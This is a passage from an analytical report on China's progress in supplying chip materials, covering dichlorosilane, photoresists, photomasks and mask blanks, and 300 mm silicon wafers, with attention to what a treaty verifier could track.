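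Dichlorosilane shares a customs code with other chemicals, so the ministry could not use China's customs statistics to work out how much the country imported. It relied on an industry body's estimate instead. A treaty verifier adding up published customs data would have the same problem and would need the suppliers' invoices.

### Has the money worked?

State funding has created suppliers but has done much less to bring them customers. CSIS puts total public funding for the chip effort at about $150 billion. Yet Chinese toolmakers had only a small share of their home market in 2021, seven years after the Big Fund began, because fabs preferred foreign machines. Their share then rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. CSIS attributes this rise to the export controls, which made fabs worry about losing their foreign suppliers.

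These figures are for tools, but dichlorosilane fits the same pattern. Sanfu had its plant by 2022 but barely used it. In its 2026 half-year report, Heyuan Gas told investors that the dumping case and the risk of losing Japanese supplies should speed up fabs' testing of local gas. That forecast serves Heyuan's interests, but it is plausible. Subsidies still helped, since without them fabs would have had fewer Chinese suppliers to turn to when the controls arrived.

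The waste is easier to document. Sanfu plans to expand to 850 tonnes a year, and Jinhong is adding 200 tonnes, partly funded by a convertible bond. Together they could make about twice what China was using in early 2025, not counting Heyuan. The most notorious failure, Wuhan Hongxin, was a chip fab rather than a materials plant. It had local government backing and a planned budget of 128 billion yuan, but collapsed in 2020 without making a commercial chip.

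Since July 2022, corruption investigators have detained several Big Fund executives, including Ding Wenwu, the fund's former general manager, and Lu Jun, who ran the company that manages its investments. According to the policy briefing on the fund's sales, both are still awaiting trial. The cases reflect very badly on the fund's management, but they don't establish how much money it lost or whether any materials investment was corrupt. The fund has also been selling many of its older holdings this year. Profits on those sales would show that investors value the companies, but investor demand is a poor guide to whether fabs use their products.

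A government that fears an embargo may be willing to pay for some of this excess capacity. Although an idle gas plant is normally a bad investment, it becomes a useful reserve if Japanese shipments stop, provided that fabs have already qualified its gas.

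## Can Chinese firms supply photoresist for advanced chips?

Chinese firms already sell KrF resist to domestic fabs in commercial quantities. They have only recently begun to deliver ArF immersion resist, which is used to print the finest layers of SMIC's 7 nm chips. The known volumes are small, and foreign suppliers, mostly Japanese, still provide almost all of what Chinese fabs use. China has enough resist factories but too few recipes that fabs have approved, and the chemistry makes those recipes slow to develop.

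### How the resist works

A KrF or ArF resist is mostly solvent, which evaporates after the resist has coated the wafer and leaves a solid film of a polymer called the resin. The film also contains a photoacid generator, which releases acid when light hits it, and a small amount of quencher, a base that neutralises acid. The broker HTI (2022) puts the resin at less than 10% of a KrF resist and less than 5% of an ArF resist.

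Before exposure, the resin does not dissolve in the developer, an alkaline solution, because protective chemical groups cover the parts of the resin that would react with it. Exposure releases acid in the bright parts of the pattern but barely changes the resin. The fab then bakes the wafer for about a minute. In the heat, an acid molecule breaks off a protective group without being used up, so it can go on to remove others. A single molecule can remove hundreds of groups this way, which is why chemists call the resist "chemically amplified". The developer then dissolves the exposed resin and leaves the rest.

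According to Murashige's *Trends in High-End Photoresists* (2023), a report for the Japanese bank Mizuho, fabs need this amplification because the light became weaker with each move to a shorter wavelength, and baking makes up for the missing exposure.

The acid drifts sideways while it works. A drift of 10 nm hardly matters in a line 150 nm wide, but it is a quarter of the width of a 40 nm line. The quencher neutralises acid that strays into the dark areas, but it also neutralises some of the acid in the bright areas, so the lithography machine has to expose each wafer for longer and processes fewer per hour. Murashige describes a trade-off between resolution, roughness and sensitivity, in which improving one usually makes another worse.

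Roughness means the edges of a printed line are uneven. Light arrives at random, and the resin and acid generator never mix perfectly, so some spots along the edge dissolve more than their neighbours. Unevenness of a few nanometres can make neighbouring transistors behave differently. Defects have other causes, such as a bubble, or a clump of polymer that gets through the filters and joins two lines. A resist maker has to control both roughness and defects in every batch.

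KrF and ArF resists also need different resins. KrF makers mostly use polyhydroxystyrene, a polymer whose many benzene rings help it withstand etching. Those rings absorb so much 193 nm light that too little would reach the bottom of the film, so ArF makers use acrylic polymers instead and attach bulky carbon cages to recover some of the etch resistance. An immersion resist also has to work under a moving layer of water. It must not leak acid generator into the water, where it could contaminate the lens, and its surface must repel water well enough that no droplets stay behind and damage the pattern.

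### Which layers need which resist

Fabs use the cheapest resist that can print a given layer, so even a 7 nm chip has many layers that don't need immersion. The simplest layers use i-line resist, an older type for 365 nm light that works without chemical amplification. Founder Securities (2026), a Chinese broker, gives these rough counts:

| Chip | Main demand for resist |
|---|---|
| Logic, 130–90 nm | About 20 i-line layers, more than half the total |
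| Logic, 65–16 nm | 25–30 KrF layers |
| Logic, 7 nm | More than 35 ArF immersion layers |
| DRAM below 18 nm | KrF for over half the layers, ArF dry and ArF immersion for about a quarter each |
| 3D NAND flash | Mostly KrF, with more layers as the stack grows |

Dry ArF resist covers the process nodes between those of KrF and immersion resist. Red Avenue's *2025 年半年度报告* (2025), a half-year report from one of the main Chinese suppliers, lists it for 90–65 nm processes and immersion resist for 45–7 nm.

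These counts suggest that YMTC, which makes flash memory, can replace much of its imported resist once Chinese KrF products are good enough. SMIC can't do the same on its 7 nm lines, because KrF resist would help only with the coarser layers, and a wafer that lacks even one of its 35 immersion layers is unusable. AI chips also add to demand for resist because they use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked DRAM chips. Founder Securities estimates that doubling the height of the stack roughly doubles the number of lithography steps.

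### Plants, samples and passed tests

Resist production capacity is a poor measure of progress because an advanced fab uses little resist. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month, making 7 nm chips with 35 immersion layers, would use about 17,000 litres of immersion resist a year (roughly 17 tonnes), assuming 2 ml per coat.

Nata Opto-electronic, one of the first Chinese companies to make ArF resist, can produce 50 tonnes a year, according to TrendForce's *China Pushes Advanced Photoresist as Xuzhou B&C Targets KrF and ArF* (2026). That would be enough for almost three such fabs. Dinglong, better known for its polishing pads, has a 30-tonne line for KrF and ArF resist and started a 300-tonne line on 20 March 2026. Hengkun raised about 1 billion yuan when it went public, and TrendForce reports that the projects this money is funding should add about 500 tonnes of KrF and ArF capacity. If they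 reach their stated capacity, these three companies could cover a large part of what China's advanced fabs use.

Even within ArF resist, dense lines, contact holes and the masks for ion implantation need different formulas, and a fab approves each formula for particular layers. This is why Dinglong is working on more than 40 KrF and ArF resists. By June 2026 it had sent customers samples of nearly 30, and more than ten had reached tests with gallon-sized batches, according to Huanqiu (2026), a Chinese news site. Only eight had bulk orders. That is fast for a company that entered the business in 2022, but counting every "developed" resist would overstate its progress about fivefold.

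Other companies' claims need similar care. Six ArF resists from Nata had passed customer tests by the end of 2025, according to Zhao's *前驱体与电子特气基本盘稳健，ArF光刻胶产业化进程加快* (2026), a broker's note. It is unclear how many layers those six cover, or at which nodes. Six resists for undemanding layers of a 45 nm chip would be much less useful to SMIC than one for the most tightly spaced wiring at 7 nm.

Xuzhou B&C makes its own resins and acid generators as well as finished resist, and it has sold materials to the Japanese resist maker JSR since 2012. Huawei's investment arm invested 300 million yuan in Xuzhou B&C in 2021. Its chairman, Fu Zhiwei, said in March 2026 that its mid- to high-end KrF and ArF products had passed tests at leading chipmakers and were beginning to sell in larger amounts. But in the same month the company set a goal of mass-producing several core resist materials for advanced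 nodes within five years, or by 2031, which suggests that its most advanced products are not close to ready.

Advanced fabs also need ordinary materials, so a company that supplies them doesn't necessarily make advanced photoresist. TrendForce says Hengkun, for example, provides "photoresist solutions" to fabs that make logic chips below 14 nm, which sounds like immersion resist. But while Hengkun was applying to go public, the investment site 市值风云 (2025) reported that the products it supplied in volume were KrF resist, i-line resist and two coatings that go underneath the resist. Its ArF resist was still in customer tests.

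### Paid deliveries

Revenue is harder to inflate than capacity or test results, and the published ArF figures are very small. *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* (Ma, 2026) reports that Nata's ArF revenue passed 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, in 2024. Its resist revenue passed 20 million yuan in 2025. If Nata had sold its full capacity of 50 tonnes for 20 million yuan, the price would have been about 400 yuan ($56) per kilogram. ArF resist normally costs several times as much, so most of the plant was probably idle.

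Dinglong has published the best evidence of use in production. In June 2026, Dinglong's *Announcement on Voluntary Disclosure of Progress on Significant Orders* (2026) reported that the company had delivered hundreds of gallons of immersion ArF and KrF resists to two leading Chinese chipmakers, which were using them in mass production. The two chipmakers had then ordered nearly 1,000 gallons more. Repeat orders are stronger evidence than first orders, because a fab that had seen its yield drop would not have reordered.

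The volumes are still small. A thousand gallons is about 3,800 litres, a little over 1% of what Dinglong's two lines can make in a year. Even if all of it were immersion resist, it would last the 7 nm fab in the example less than three months. Dinglong did not name the two customers or say which layers they print with its resist.

Dinglong's *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), published in March, states that China has not yet reached large-scale production of KrF, ArF or EUV resist, but also that Dinglong's own products are in stable batch supply and cover every process and size. Both statements can be true if "batch supply" means a few hundred gallons, which is probably what the phrase means in other companies' filings too.

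Red Avenue, which controls the resist maker Kempur, has much larger sales. It sold 290 million yuan of chip resist in the first nine months of 2025, more than any other Chinese company, according to China Post Securities (2026). In the first half of 2026, its revenue from semiconductor materials, which also include polishing pads and solvents, rose 60% to almost 307 million yuan. Red Avenue (2026) also says that several of its ArF resists are now in stable volume supply and that their sales grew by nearly 300%. It doesn't give ArF revenue, which may still be small despite that growth, since the company would have good reason to publish an impressive figure.

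TrendForce cites a Chinese report that Red Avenue holds more than 40% of China's KrF resist market, but that can't be right. The world market for chip resist was $2.89 billion in 2025, and China accounted for about a quarter of it, or roughly 5 billion yuan, according to market data in Shanghai Sinyang's *2026 年半年度报告* (2026). KrF makes up about a third of Chinese resist sales, according to a forecast in Dinglong's annual report. Forty percent of that third would be nearly 700 million yuan a year, far more than Red Avenue earns from all its chip resists. The 40% figure might be Red Avenue's share of the KrF resist that Chinese companies make.

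Shanghai Sinyang's results suggest that good relations with fabs are not enough to make resist sales grow quickly. The company sells plating, cleaning, etching and polishing chemicals, and more than 80% of China's 300 mm production lines use at least one of its products as their standard material. It has also spent years on resist and has built development and production facilities for i-line, KrF, dry ArF and immersion resists. Yet resist was the slowest-growing of its five main chip product lines in the first half of 2026. Resist sales grew by 27%, while sales of etching fluids grew by more than 70% and polishing slurries by 140%.

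The title of Levi Li's March 2026 article in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES, *China's photoresist push moves from lab wins to mass supply*, fairly describes KrF photoresist but was premature for ArF. Founder Securities cites trade-association figures that put Chinese suppliers' share at about 3% for KrF and under 1% for ArF. Those figures may predate this year's deliveries, but known ArF sales are too small to have raised the ArF share much.

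Chinese fabs are now doing more to help domestic resist makers. A supplier normally adjusts its resist to suit the fab's process, but Founder Securities reports that the main Chinese logic and memory makers are adjusting their processes to suit domestic resist. An investment firm backed by YMTC has put 40 million yuan into Hengkun, and DIGITIMES's *China moves into high-end photoresist production* credits YMTC with supporting Dinglong's expansion. This help could matter more than a few hundred more tonnes of capacity, because a resist maker learns most from seeing how its product fails on a real production line.

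### EUV resist and anti-reflective coatings

EUV resist is still in research and development in China. Only JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK) and Shin-Etsu, all Japanese companies, can mass-produce it. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as an ArF photon, so the same dose of light contains about a fourteenth as many photons. With fewer photons, the position of each edge varies more at random, which makes the lines rougher. Each photon also knocks loose electrons that travel some distance before releasing acid, which blurs the image.

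Resist makers are trying several ways around this. One is to attach the acid generator to the resin so that the two can't separate. Another is to replace the usual chemistry with a metal oxide, often of tin, which absorbs EUV light better and hardens where the light hits it. In 2021 JSR bought the American company Inpria, the leading developer of liquid metal-oxide resists. Lam Research has developed a version that a machine deposits as a vapour.

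Chinese companies can study all of this in published research, but they have nowhere to test an EUV resist under production conditions. Even Japanese makers had to fly their newest EUV resists to Taiwan, South Korea, the United States or Belgium for testing in 2023, because Japan had no suitable machines. Test sites in those places are mostly closed to Chinese companies. This matters little while China's fabs have no EUV machines, but it would become a serious problem if a Chinese toolmaker produced a working EUV machine before a domestic resist was ready.

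Chinese suppliers are further along with the coatings that fabs use with resist. Light that passes through the resist can bounce off the film below and expose areas that should stay dark, so the fab first applies a bottom anti-reflective coating to absorb it. On fine layers the resist is also too thin to survive a long etch, so the fab puts down a thick layer of carbon, then an anti-reflective layer containing silicon, then the resist. It etches the pattern down through one layer at a time, and the carbon serves as the mask for the long etch.

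By mid-2025 Hengkun was supplying the ordinary anti-reflective coating and the carbon layer in volume. Customers were still testing its silicon-based coating and its top coating, which fabs can put over the resist to protect it from water. An anti-reflective coating from Red Avenue has also passed tests at several Chinese customers. A fab that changes a coating under the resist usually has to retune the resist, so buying Chinese coatings does not end its dependence on Japanese resist. It may even have to keep a particular Japanese resist because the rest of the stack depends on it.

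### Japan's hold on the market

Five companies have long held about 85% of the world photoresist market: JSR, TOK, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm of Japan, and DuPont of the United States. TrendForce estimates the four Japanese companies' combined share at more than 70%, while AMRO estimates 87% for Japan's leading four. The sources probably define the market differently, but no Chinese company comes close to the leaders by either estimate.

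The Japanese company TOK began developing resists in 1962. Murashige attributes Japan's lead partly to long cooperation between resist makers and the smaller companies that supply their ingredients. The newest resists need a separate reactor for each building block of the polymer to avoid contamination, and few suppliers will pay for one unless they trust that orders will follow. Chinese resist makers are still building these supplier relationships, and many import their resins and acid generators.

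Murashige advised the Japanese industry to keep earning money from mid-range resist in China while protecting its most advanced technology. Three years later, Japanese companies are still selling there, but Chinese companies are building their own supply chains.

Japan's dominance is useful to a treaty verifier because only a handful of companies would need to open their sales records. Customs statistics would help much less. Murashige puts Japan's resist exports to China at about 16,000 tonnes a year, using a customs category that covers photographic chemicals in general. A 7 nm fab would need 17 tonnes of immersion resist a year, about a thousandth of that total and far too little to stand out.

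## Can China make the photomasks and mask blanks that multipatterning needs?

SMIC makes most of the masks for its advanced chips itself, but the best mask blanks still come from abroad, mainly from Japan. Chinese companies that make masks for other firms are far behind SMIC. As of May 2026, none was selling masks for 40 nm or 28 nm chips in volume. Multipatterning adds to the problem because every extra exposure needs another mask, and the masks for the same layer have to match closely.

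### From quartz plate to finished mask

A mask blank starts as a square plate of synthetic quartz, about 15 cm across and 6 mm thick. Quartz lets deep ultraviolet light through and barely expands when heated. The blank maker polishes the plate, sputters one or more thin films onto it, usually adds a layer of resist, and checks it for defects. Longtu (2026), a mask maker in Shenzhen, told the Shanghai Stock Exchange when asked about a planned share sale that a plate for chips above 350 nm has to be flat to within 2 micrometres, and one for 40–28 nm chips to within half a micrometre.

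A binary blank has an opaque film, normally chromium, so every point on the finished mask either blocks the light or lets it through. This works well down to about 130 nm. On finer patterns, light from neighbouring openings spreads into the dark strip between them and adds up, which can expose resist that should stay dark.

A phase-shift blank has a film of molybdenum silicide beneath the chromium. The film lets through about 6% of the light and delays it by half a wavelength, so that it partly cancels the light spreading in from the openings. A half-wavelength delay requires a film thickness of λ / [2(n − 1)], where λ is the wavelength and n is the film's refractive index. For ArF light and an index of about 2.4, the thickness is 69 nm. An error of one nanometre shifts the phase by 2.6 degrees, so the blank maker has to control the thickness tightly across the whole plate.

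For some critical layers at 28 nm and below, mask makers return to a binary design but replace the thick chromium with a thinner film of opaque molybdenum silicide, because a thick film would disturb the light in an immersion machine.

The mask maker writes the circuit pattern into the resist with an electron beam. The lithography machine shrinks the image fourfold, so a 40 nm line on the wafer is 160 nm wide on the mask. But the beam draws the features piece by piece, which Longtu says takes from tens of minutes to more than ten hours per mask. The mask maker then develops the resist and etches the pattern into the film. A phase-shift mask needs a second round of coating, writing and etching to remove unwanted chromium.

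The mask maker then cleans, inspects and repairs the mask. A flaw on a mask is much worse than a flaw on a wafer, because the machine prints it again with every exposure. Finally, the mask maker glues on the pellicle, which keeps dust far enough from the pattern to be out of focus. The glue can bend the plate slightly and move the pattern.

Such small movements matter a lot in multipatterning. Suppose two masks print alternate 20 nm lines in a pattern that repeats every 40 nm. If the second mask's lines land 4 nm off, the gaps between lines alternate between 16 and 24 nm instead of staying at 20 nm. Masks are only one source of such errors, but a fab can't correct a pattern that is misplaced on the mask just by moving the wafer.

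### How many masks does a 7 nm chip need?

Fedasiuk and Torres give figures of about 80 lithography steps and a dozen critical layers. If the 80 steps count each layer once and every exposure has its own mask, a chip design needs about 68 + 12k masks, where k is the number of exposures per critical layer.

| Exposures per critical layer | Masks for the 12 critical layers | Masks for the whole chip | Increase |
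|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 80 | – |
| 2 | 24 | 92 | 15% |
| 3 | 36 | 104 | 30% |
| 4 | 48 | 116 | 45% |

The real increase is probably towards the lower end. Fedasiuk and Torres don't make clear whether their 80 steps already include the repeated exposures. They may well, since TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without EUV. If so, the set has about 80 masks, and a fab that could print every layer in one exposure would need only 68, 56 or 44, depending on how many exposures it saved.

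The sidewall method also needs fewer masks than repeated exposure. It uses one for the coarse pattern and a second to trim the finished lines. If one trimming mask per layer is enough, the total is 92 masks, even where the lines end up four times as dense.

Longtu says a full set runs from a few dozen masks to more than a hundred, which fits these numbers. Only a few masks in each set have to meet the finest standard, since the coarser layers of an advanced chip can use cheaper ones.

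A larger mask set is expensive but doesn't require an enormous mask shop. Longtu expects each electron-beam writer on its planned 40–28 nm line to produce 170–230 masks a month. At the lower rate, one machine could write all 116 masks in about three weeks. If 7 nm masks took three times as long, the job would take about two months.

### Who makes masks in China?

Fabs' own mask shops account for about 65% of the world market for chip masks, according to Guanshi (2026), a display-parts company in Nanjing that has moved into chip masks. Their share is even larger for advanced chips, because the masks contain a fab's process secrets and are hard to make. Guanshi lists SMIC, Intel, Samsung and TSMC among the chipmakers that mainly supply their own masks below 28 nm. For older chips, SMIC also buys from merchant mask makers, which sell to many customers.

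SMIC would have trouble buying its advanced masks because no merchant mask maker in mainland China can produce them, and US rules restrict many phase-shift masks for ArF machines. Those rules don't restrict DUV blanks, so SMIC can import the blanks and write the masks itself.

The Chinese merchants still earn most of their money from older chips or from displays. Longtu and Guanshi describe their own progress and that of their rivals in their filings:

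| Mask maker | Finest node in volume | Being tested or developed | Finest node planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guanshi | 65 nm, some products | 55 nm and 40 nm | 28 nm |
| Longtu | 90 nm | 65 nm | 28 nm |
| Newway, with its affiliate Luxin | 90 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
| Disi, part of China Resources Microelectronics | 90 nm | 55 nm and 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Qingyi | 180 nm | 130–65 nm | 65 nm |
| Jingrui, partly owned by the chipmaker Nexchip | None yet | – | 28 nm, from 2027 |

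Some of the entries listed as volume production have brought in little revenue. Guanshi appears to lead, but its mask business had brought in about 22 million yuan ($3 million) in total by the end of February 2026. Chinese demand for chip masks was worth an estimated 18.7 billion yuan in 2025. Longtu earned 244 million yuan that year from binary masks and 2 million from phase-shift masks, which it needs for its move to finer nodes. Its new plant in Zhuhai ran at a third of capacity.

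Longtu told the exchange that its 28 nm project faces no major uncertainty. But it had not yet bought the machines, so it could not make even a trial mask, and four of its nine research projects for the new line were unfinished. In its favour, the company moved from 130 nm to 90 nm within about two years of applying to go public. Still, it expects the mask writers to take more than two years to order, install and tune, and customers to spend another 18 to 24 months on tests, so an order placed in 2026 would lead to volume sales in about 2030.

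The planned line also shows how much mask makers depend on foreign machines. Its 32 main machines would cost 1.68 billion yuan, about $235 million, including 528 million for inspection machines and 340 million for electron-beam writers. Longtu buys its writers from NuFlare and JEOL in Japan and its inspection machines from KLA in the United States. It names possible Chinese replacements for both, and its Zhuhai plant already uses some Chinese inspection machines. But Longtu treats switching away from foreign suppliers as a slow fallback for extreme circumstances.

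Newway's progress on chip masks comes mostly through Luxin, in which it owns a stake. Newway ranks sixth in the world in display masks and wants to raise 1.38 billion yuan, mainly for another display-mask plant (Newway, 2026). Its own latest chip-mask expansion covers only 130 nm and above. Qingyi is also a large display-mask maker, but of the 1.2 billion yuan it raised in 2025, it set aside about half for chip masks.

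The biggest new project is Jingrui's 6 billion yuan plant, which is designed to make 38,400 masks a year. The chipmaker Nexchip has been interested in masks since at least 2024, when DIGITIMES reported that it wanted to start mass-producing its own that year.

Until these plants are ready, most Chinese fabs that don't make their own 40–28 nm masks will keep buying from Tekscend and DNP of Japan and Photronics of the United States. Longtu says the three have a near-monopoly on merchant sales at those nodes in China. Some of these masks are made in China, at a joint plant that Photronics and DNP opened in Xiamen in 2019.

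Guanshi cites industry estimates that Chinese companies supply about 10% of the country's chip masks and 3% of the high-end ones. These figures almost certainly exclude SMIC's own mask shop, which makes most of the masks for the country's most advanced logic chips. They probably cover only the merchant market, meaning masks that chipmakers buy from outside suppliers, so they make China look more dependent on foreign masks than it is.

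### Who makes the blanks?

Longtu buys its blanks mainly from two Japanese companies, Hoya and Shin-Etsu, and its pellicles from Shin-Etsu and Mitsui, also Japanese. Two Chinese companies, Chuanxin in Shanghai and Shaoguang in Changsha, already supply it with blanks, but only for less demanding masks. Longtu says their quality is improving and hopes to use more of their products.

South Korea's experience suggests that China will need years to develop its own high-end mask blanks. In 2020, when two companies dominated the world market, the South Korean materials company SKC announced that it was making prototypes of high-end blanks at a new plant in Cheonan and hoped to start selling them that year (SKC, 2020). *SK Hynix to procure blank masks from own affiliate* (Noh, 2024) reported that the memory maker SK Hynix had begun buying the blanks in 2023. SKC's subsidiary SK Enpulse had started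 the business in 2018, so it needed about five years to win this customer, even though both companies belong to the same group.

The Chinese company Juhe, also known in English as Fusion New Material, has now bought that business. Juhe mainly makes conductive pastes for solar cells. In September 2025 it agreed to buy SK Enpulse's blank operations for 68 billion won, or $49 million, with an investment firm as a minority partner (Yicai's *China’s Fusion New Material Gains on Plan to Buy Chip Raw Material*). The sale closed in March 2026 for less, at 298 million yuan, or about $42 million (GMT8 Press' *Aggregate Materials*, 2026). Juhe now indirectly owns almost 97% of Lumina Mask, the South Korean company that holds the business. The transfer of 29 US patent applications was still under way at the time.

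The purchase could save China years of work. SK Enpulse specialised in ArF and phase-shift blanks, the types that Chinese blank makers find hardest, and it supplied SK Hynix, a leading memory maker. Juhe (2026) told shareholders it would use the business to enter the lithography materials market quickly. But Juhe, a solar-paste company, still has to keep the South Korean engineers and persuade Chinese fabs to test the blanks. Supplying SK Hynix also doesn't prove that the blanks are good enough for the most critical layers of SMIC's 7 nm chips.

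Even under Chinese ownership, as long as Lumina makes its blanks in Cheonan, South Korean customs can record every shipment to China, and the South Korean government could restrict them. This would change if Juhe built a similar coating line in China.

EUV blanks are even harder to make, though China has no immediate use for them. Hoya leads this market, and Samsung was still evaluating EUV blanks from the South Korean supplier S&S Tech in 2026, according to Digital Today.

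### Which is the tighter limit?

For chips below 28 nm, China is limited more by mask blanks than by masks. SMIC has shown it can make masks good enough for 7 nm chips, but Chinese suppliers have not shown they can make the blanks. At 40–28 nm, both masks and blanks are a problem for fabs without their own mask shops, because Chinese merchant mask makers have yet to sell masks in volume and would still need imported blanks.

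A ban on blanks would nevertheless work slowly, because a fab needs few of them. A fab might start 20,000 wafers a month and introduce 20 new designs a year, each with the full 116 masks. If its mask shop ruined one blank for every good mask, it would need 4,640 blanks a year. It would use 240,000 wafers a year, or about 52 for every blank. The year's blanks would weigh roughly 1.5 tonnes, less than a tenth of the weight of immersion resist in the earlier example.

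A fab could therefore store several years' supply of mask blanks in a small, clean room. The quartz and its films last. The resist on top ages, but a mask shop can strip it and apply a new coat. Photoresist for wafers is much harder to stockpile.

An undeclared fab would need even fewer blanks if it made only one AI chip design. On the same assumptions, one set of masks takes 232 blanks, which weigh about 75 kg. Ten sets, enough for several machines to print the same layer at once, would take 2,320 blanks and weigh about three-quarters of a tonne. A verifier with access to the sales records of Hoya, Shin-Etsu and the South Korean suppliers might notice an unexplained order for phase-shift blanks. But the order would be a poor guide to the fab's output, because the fab can print many more wafers with the same masks.

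## Can China supply its own silicon wafers and polishing materials?

Chinese companies can make more than half of the 300 mm wafers that mainland fabs need, but the fabs still import many of their best ones. Two Chinese companies, Anji and Dinglong, hold about 39% of the home market for polishing materials. Anji is solidly profitable, while China's two largest makers of 300 mm wafers lose money. Polishing is in some ways the bigger success, but much of the difference in profit comes from the cost of building a wafer plant.

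### From molten silicon to a finished wafer

A wafer maker melts very pure silicon in a quartz crucible, dips in a seed crystal and slowly pulls it up while turning it. The silicon freezes onto the seed with the same crystal orientation and forms a single cylindrical crystal, slightly wider than the finished wafer.

The pulling speed affects which defects the crystal contains. As it freezes, the crystal takes in both empty sites, where an atom is missing, and extra atoms squeezed between the sites. Most of these cancel out, and which kind is left over depends on the ratio v/G, where v is the pulling speed and G is how steeply the temperature falls just above the melt. If v/G is well above about 0.13 mm² per kelvin per minute, the empty sites gather into voids around 100 nm wide. If it is well below, the extra atoms form tangles. With a gradient of 3 kelvin per millimetre, the ideal speed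 is about 0.39 mm a minute, or 23 mm an hour. The maker has to stay close to the ideal ratio across the crystal's full 300 mm width, even though the edge cools faster than the middle.

A wire saw then cuts the crystal into discs. The maker grinds each disc's edge and faces, etches away the silicon that the saw and grinder damaged, polishes both sides, gives the front a final polish and cleans the wafer. For most logic chips, the maker also adds a layer by epitaxy, heating the wafer in a gas that contains silicon to grow a few micrometres of new crystal on the surface. The new layer copies the arrangement of atoms below but has fewer defects, and it can conduct electricity differently from the rest of the wafer.

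Prime wafers are the ones that become chips. Fabs also buy large numbers of test wafers, which they use to adjust and check their machines.

| 300 mm wafer | Main use | Most important properties |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Checking machines | Depends on the test; some grades cost as much as prime wafers |
| Polished prime | DRAM and flash memory | Few crystal defects, very flat surface |
| Epitaxial prime, lightly doped | Logic chips | Flatness, even thickness and resistance of the new layer |
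| Epitaxial prime, heavily doped | Power chips | Very low resistance in the wafer underneath |

Finer patterns need flatter wafers. An ArF immersion machine keeps its image sharp over a height of roughly λ/NA², or about 100 nm. The machine and the films already on the wafer use up part of that range, so the bare wafer's height can vary by only a few tens of nanometres within one exposure, about a millionth of the exposure's width. Particles a few tens of nanometres across can also ruin a fine pattern. Power chips have much coarser features and tolerate more unevenness, but current often flows through the full thickness of the wafer, so the silicon has to conduct very well.

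### Large volumes, low prices

The main Chinese makers of 300 mm wafers have grown very quickly. The expansion plans below come mostly from TrendForce's *China’s 12-Inch Silicon Wafers Hit the Accelerator* (2026).

| Company | Recent volume | Expansion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eswin Material | 8.1 million sold in 2025; more than 1 million a month by August 2026 | 1.8 million a month in the long term | Lost 738 million yuan in 2025 |
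| NSIG | 6.4 million sold in 2025; capacity of 850,000 a month | 11.4 billion yuan of new capital for its main 300 mm subsidiary | Lost 1.51 billion yuan in 2025 |
| Lion | 1.1 million sold in the first half of 2026 | – | Returned to profit in the first half of 2026 |
| Zhongxin | No figure | A plant for 300,000 polished wafers a month, among other projects | Wafer revenue up 57% in the first half of 2026 |
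| TCL Zhonghuan | No figure | A plant in Shenzhen for 700,000 a month | Lost 9.26 billion yuan in 2025, mostly a solar business |

TCL Zhonghuan's loss reveals little about how its chip wafer business performed, because solar products brought in 22.7 billion of its 29 billion yuan in revenue, according to EnergyTrend. Eswin is the clearest example of a company that makes only 300 mm chip wafers. Caixin Global's *China’s STAR Market Embraces Unprofitable Tech With $14.6 Billion ESWIN Debut* (2025) ranks it first in China and sixth in the world, and reports that it was still unprofitable when it listed in October 2025.

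The Chinese companies NSIG and Eswin sell 300 mm wafers for about half the world average price per square inch. NSIG's *2025年年度报告* (2026), its annual report, gives 2.44 billion yuan in revenue from 300 mm wafers, or about 380 yuan ($53) each. Eswin's revenue was about 330 yuan ($46) per wafer. SEMI (2026) puts world wafer sales in 2025 at $11.4 billion for 12,973 million square inches. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 110 square inches, so it would cost about $96 at the world average price. That average includes smaller wafers, which sell at different prices per square inch, but a gap this large suggests that the Chinese companies sell mostly cheaper grades, undercut foreign prices, or both.

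At such prices, a wafer maker struggles to pay for its plant. According to Yicai's *Chinese 12-inch Wafer King Eswin Rises on USD1.8 Billion Factory Plan*, Eswin will spend 12.5 billion yuan on a plant in Wuhan that can make 500,000 wafers a month. Over ten years at full output, the plant alone costs about 210 yuan per wafer, well over half of what Eswin now charges. At half output, it costs about 420 yuan per wafer, more than the selling price. A wafer maker therefore has a strong reason to fill its plant with any order it can get, including orders for test wafers.

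NSIG's accounts are consistent with this. The Shanghai exchange asked NSIG why it kept losing money, and the company's July 2026 reply shows that its average 300 mm wafer cost 15% more to make in 2025 than it sold for. The price had fallen 9% from the year before, while the unit cost had fallen less than 5%. About 410 million yuan of NSIG's total loss came instead from writing down two companies it had bought that make smaller wafers.

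NSIG's losses continued into 2026. It shipped over 90% more 300 mm wafers in the first quarter than a year earlier, but revenue from them rose by a little over 60%, so average revenue per wafer fell by about a sixth. Quartr's *NATIONAL SILICON INDUSTRY GROUP (688126) Q1 2026 earnings summary* records a net loss of 483 million yuan for the quarter, up from 209 million.

NSIG also made far more wafers in 2025 than it sold. Its stock more than tripled to 1.8 million wafers, more than three months' worth of sales. This matters for verification because an undeclared fab could use stockpiled wafers. If only a tenth of the stock were good enough for a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month, the fab could run for nine months without new deliveries or imports.

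### Why the best wafers still come from abroad

In July NSIG, citing a SEMI forecast, said it expected mainland fabs to reach a capacity of 3.21 million 300 mm wafers a month in 2026. NSIG, Eswin and Lion together can supply about 2 million a month, a little over 60% of that. The share of mainland demand they can meet is lower, because some of their wafers are exported and fabs need test wafers as well as those they make into chips. The planned expansions do not by themselves show that China will soon need no imports.

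Yet NSIG writes that China is still short of 300 mm wafers, especially in the middle and upper grades, while suppliers of ordinary wafers are in a price war. Capacity figures can miss this shortage because they count every wafer the same, whatever its grade. Prime wafers, not counting Eswin's best test wafers, made up only about 60% of the company's core revenue in 2025. NSIG hopes to raise the prime share of its 300 mm sales to 80–85% within one or two years.

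A plant that makes test wafers can't simply switch to making prime wafers for advanced logic. It has to control the crystal, the flatness and the particles all at once in every batch. Liao considers batch stability harder than pulling or slicing the crystal, since a defect in the wafer stays through every later step. Fabs also approve wafers product by product. A new supplier usually begins with test wafers and needs one to two years to reach volume sales of prime ones.

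Chinese wafer makers have made more progress supplying memory chipmakers than logic chipmakers. Eswin says it is the largest or second-largest supplier of 300 mm wafers to the leading Chinese memory makers among all suppliers, including foreign ones. For the leading Chinese foundries, it says only that it ranks first or second among mainland suppliers. This suggests that foreign companies still supply more of the logic wafers.

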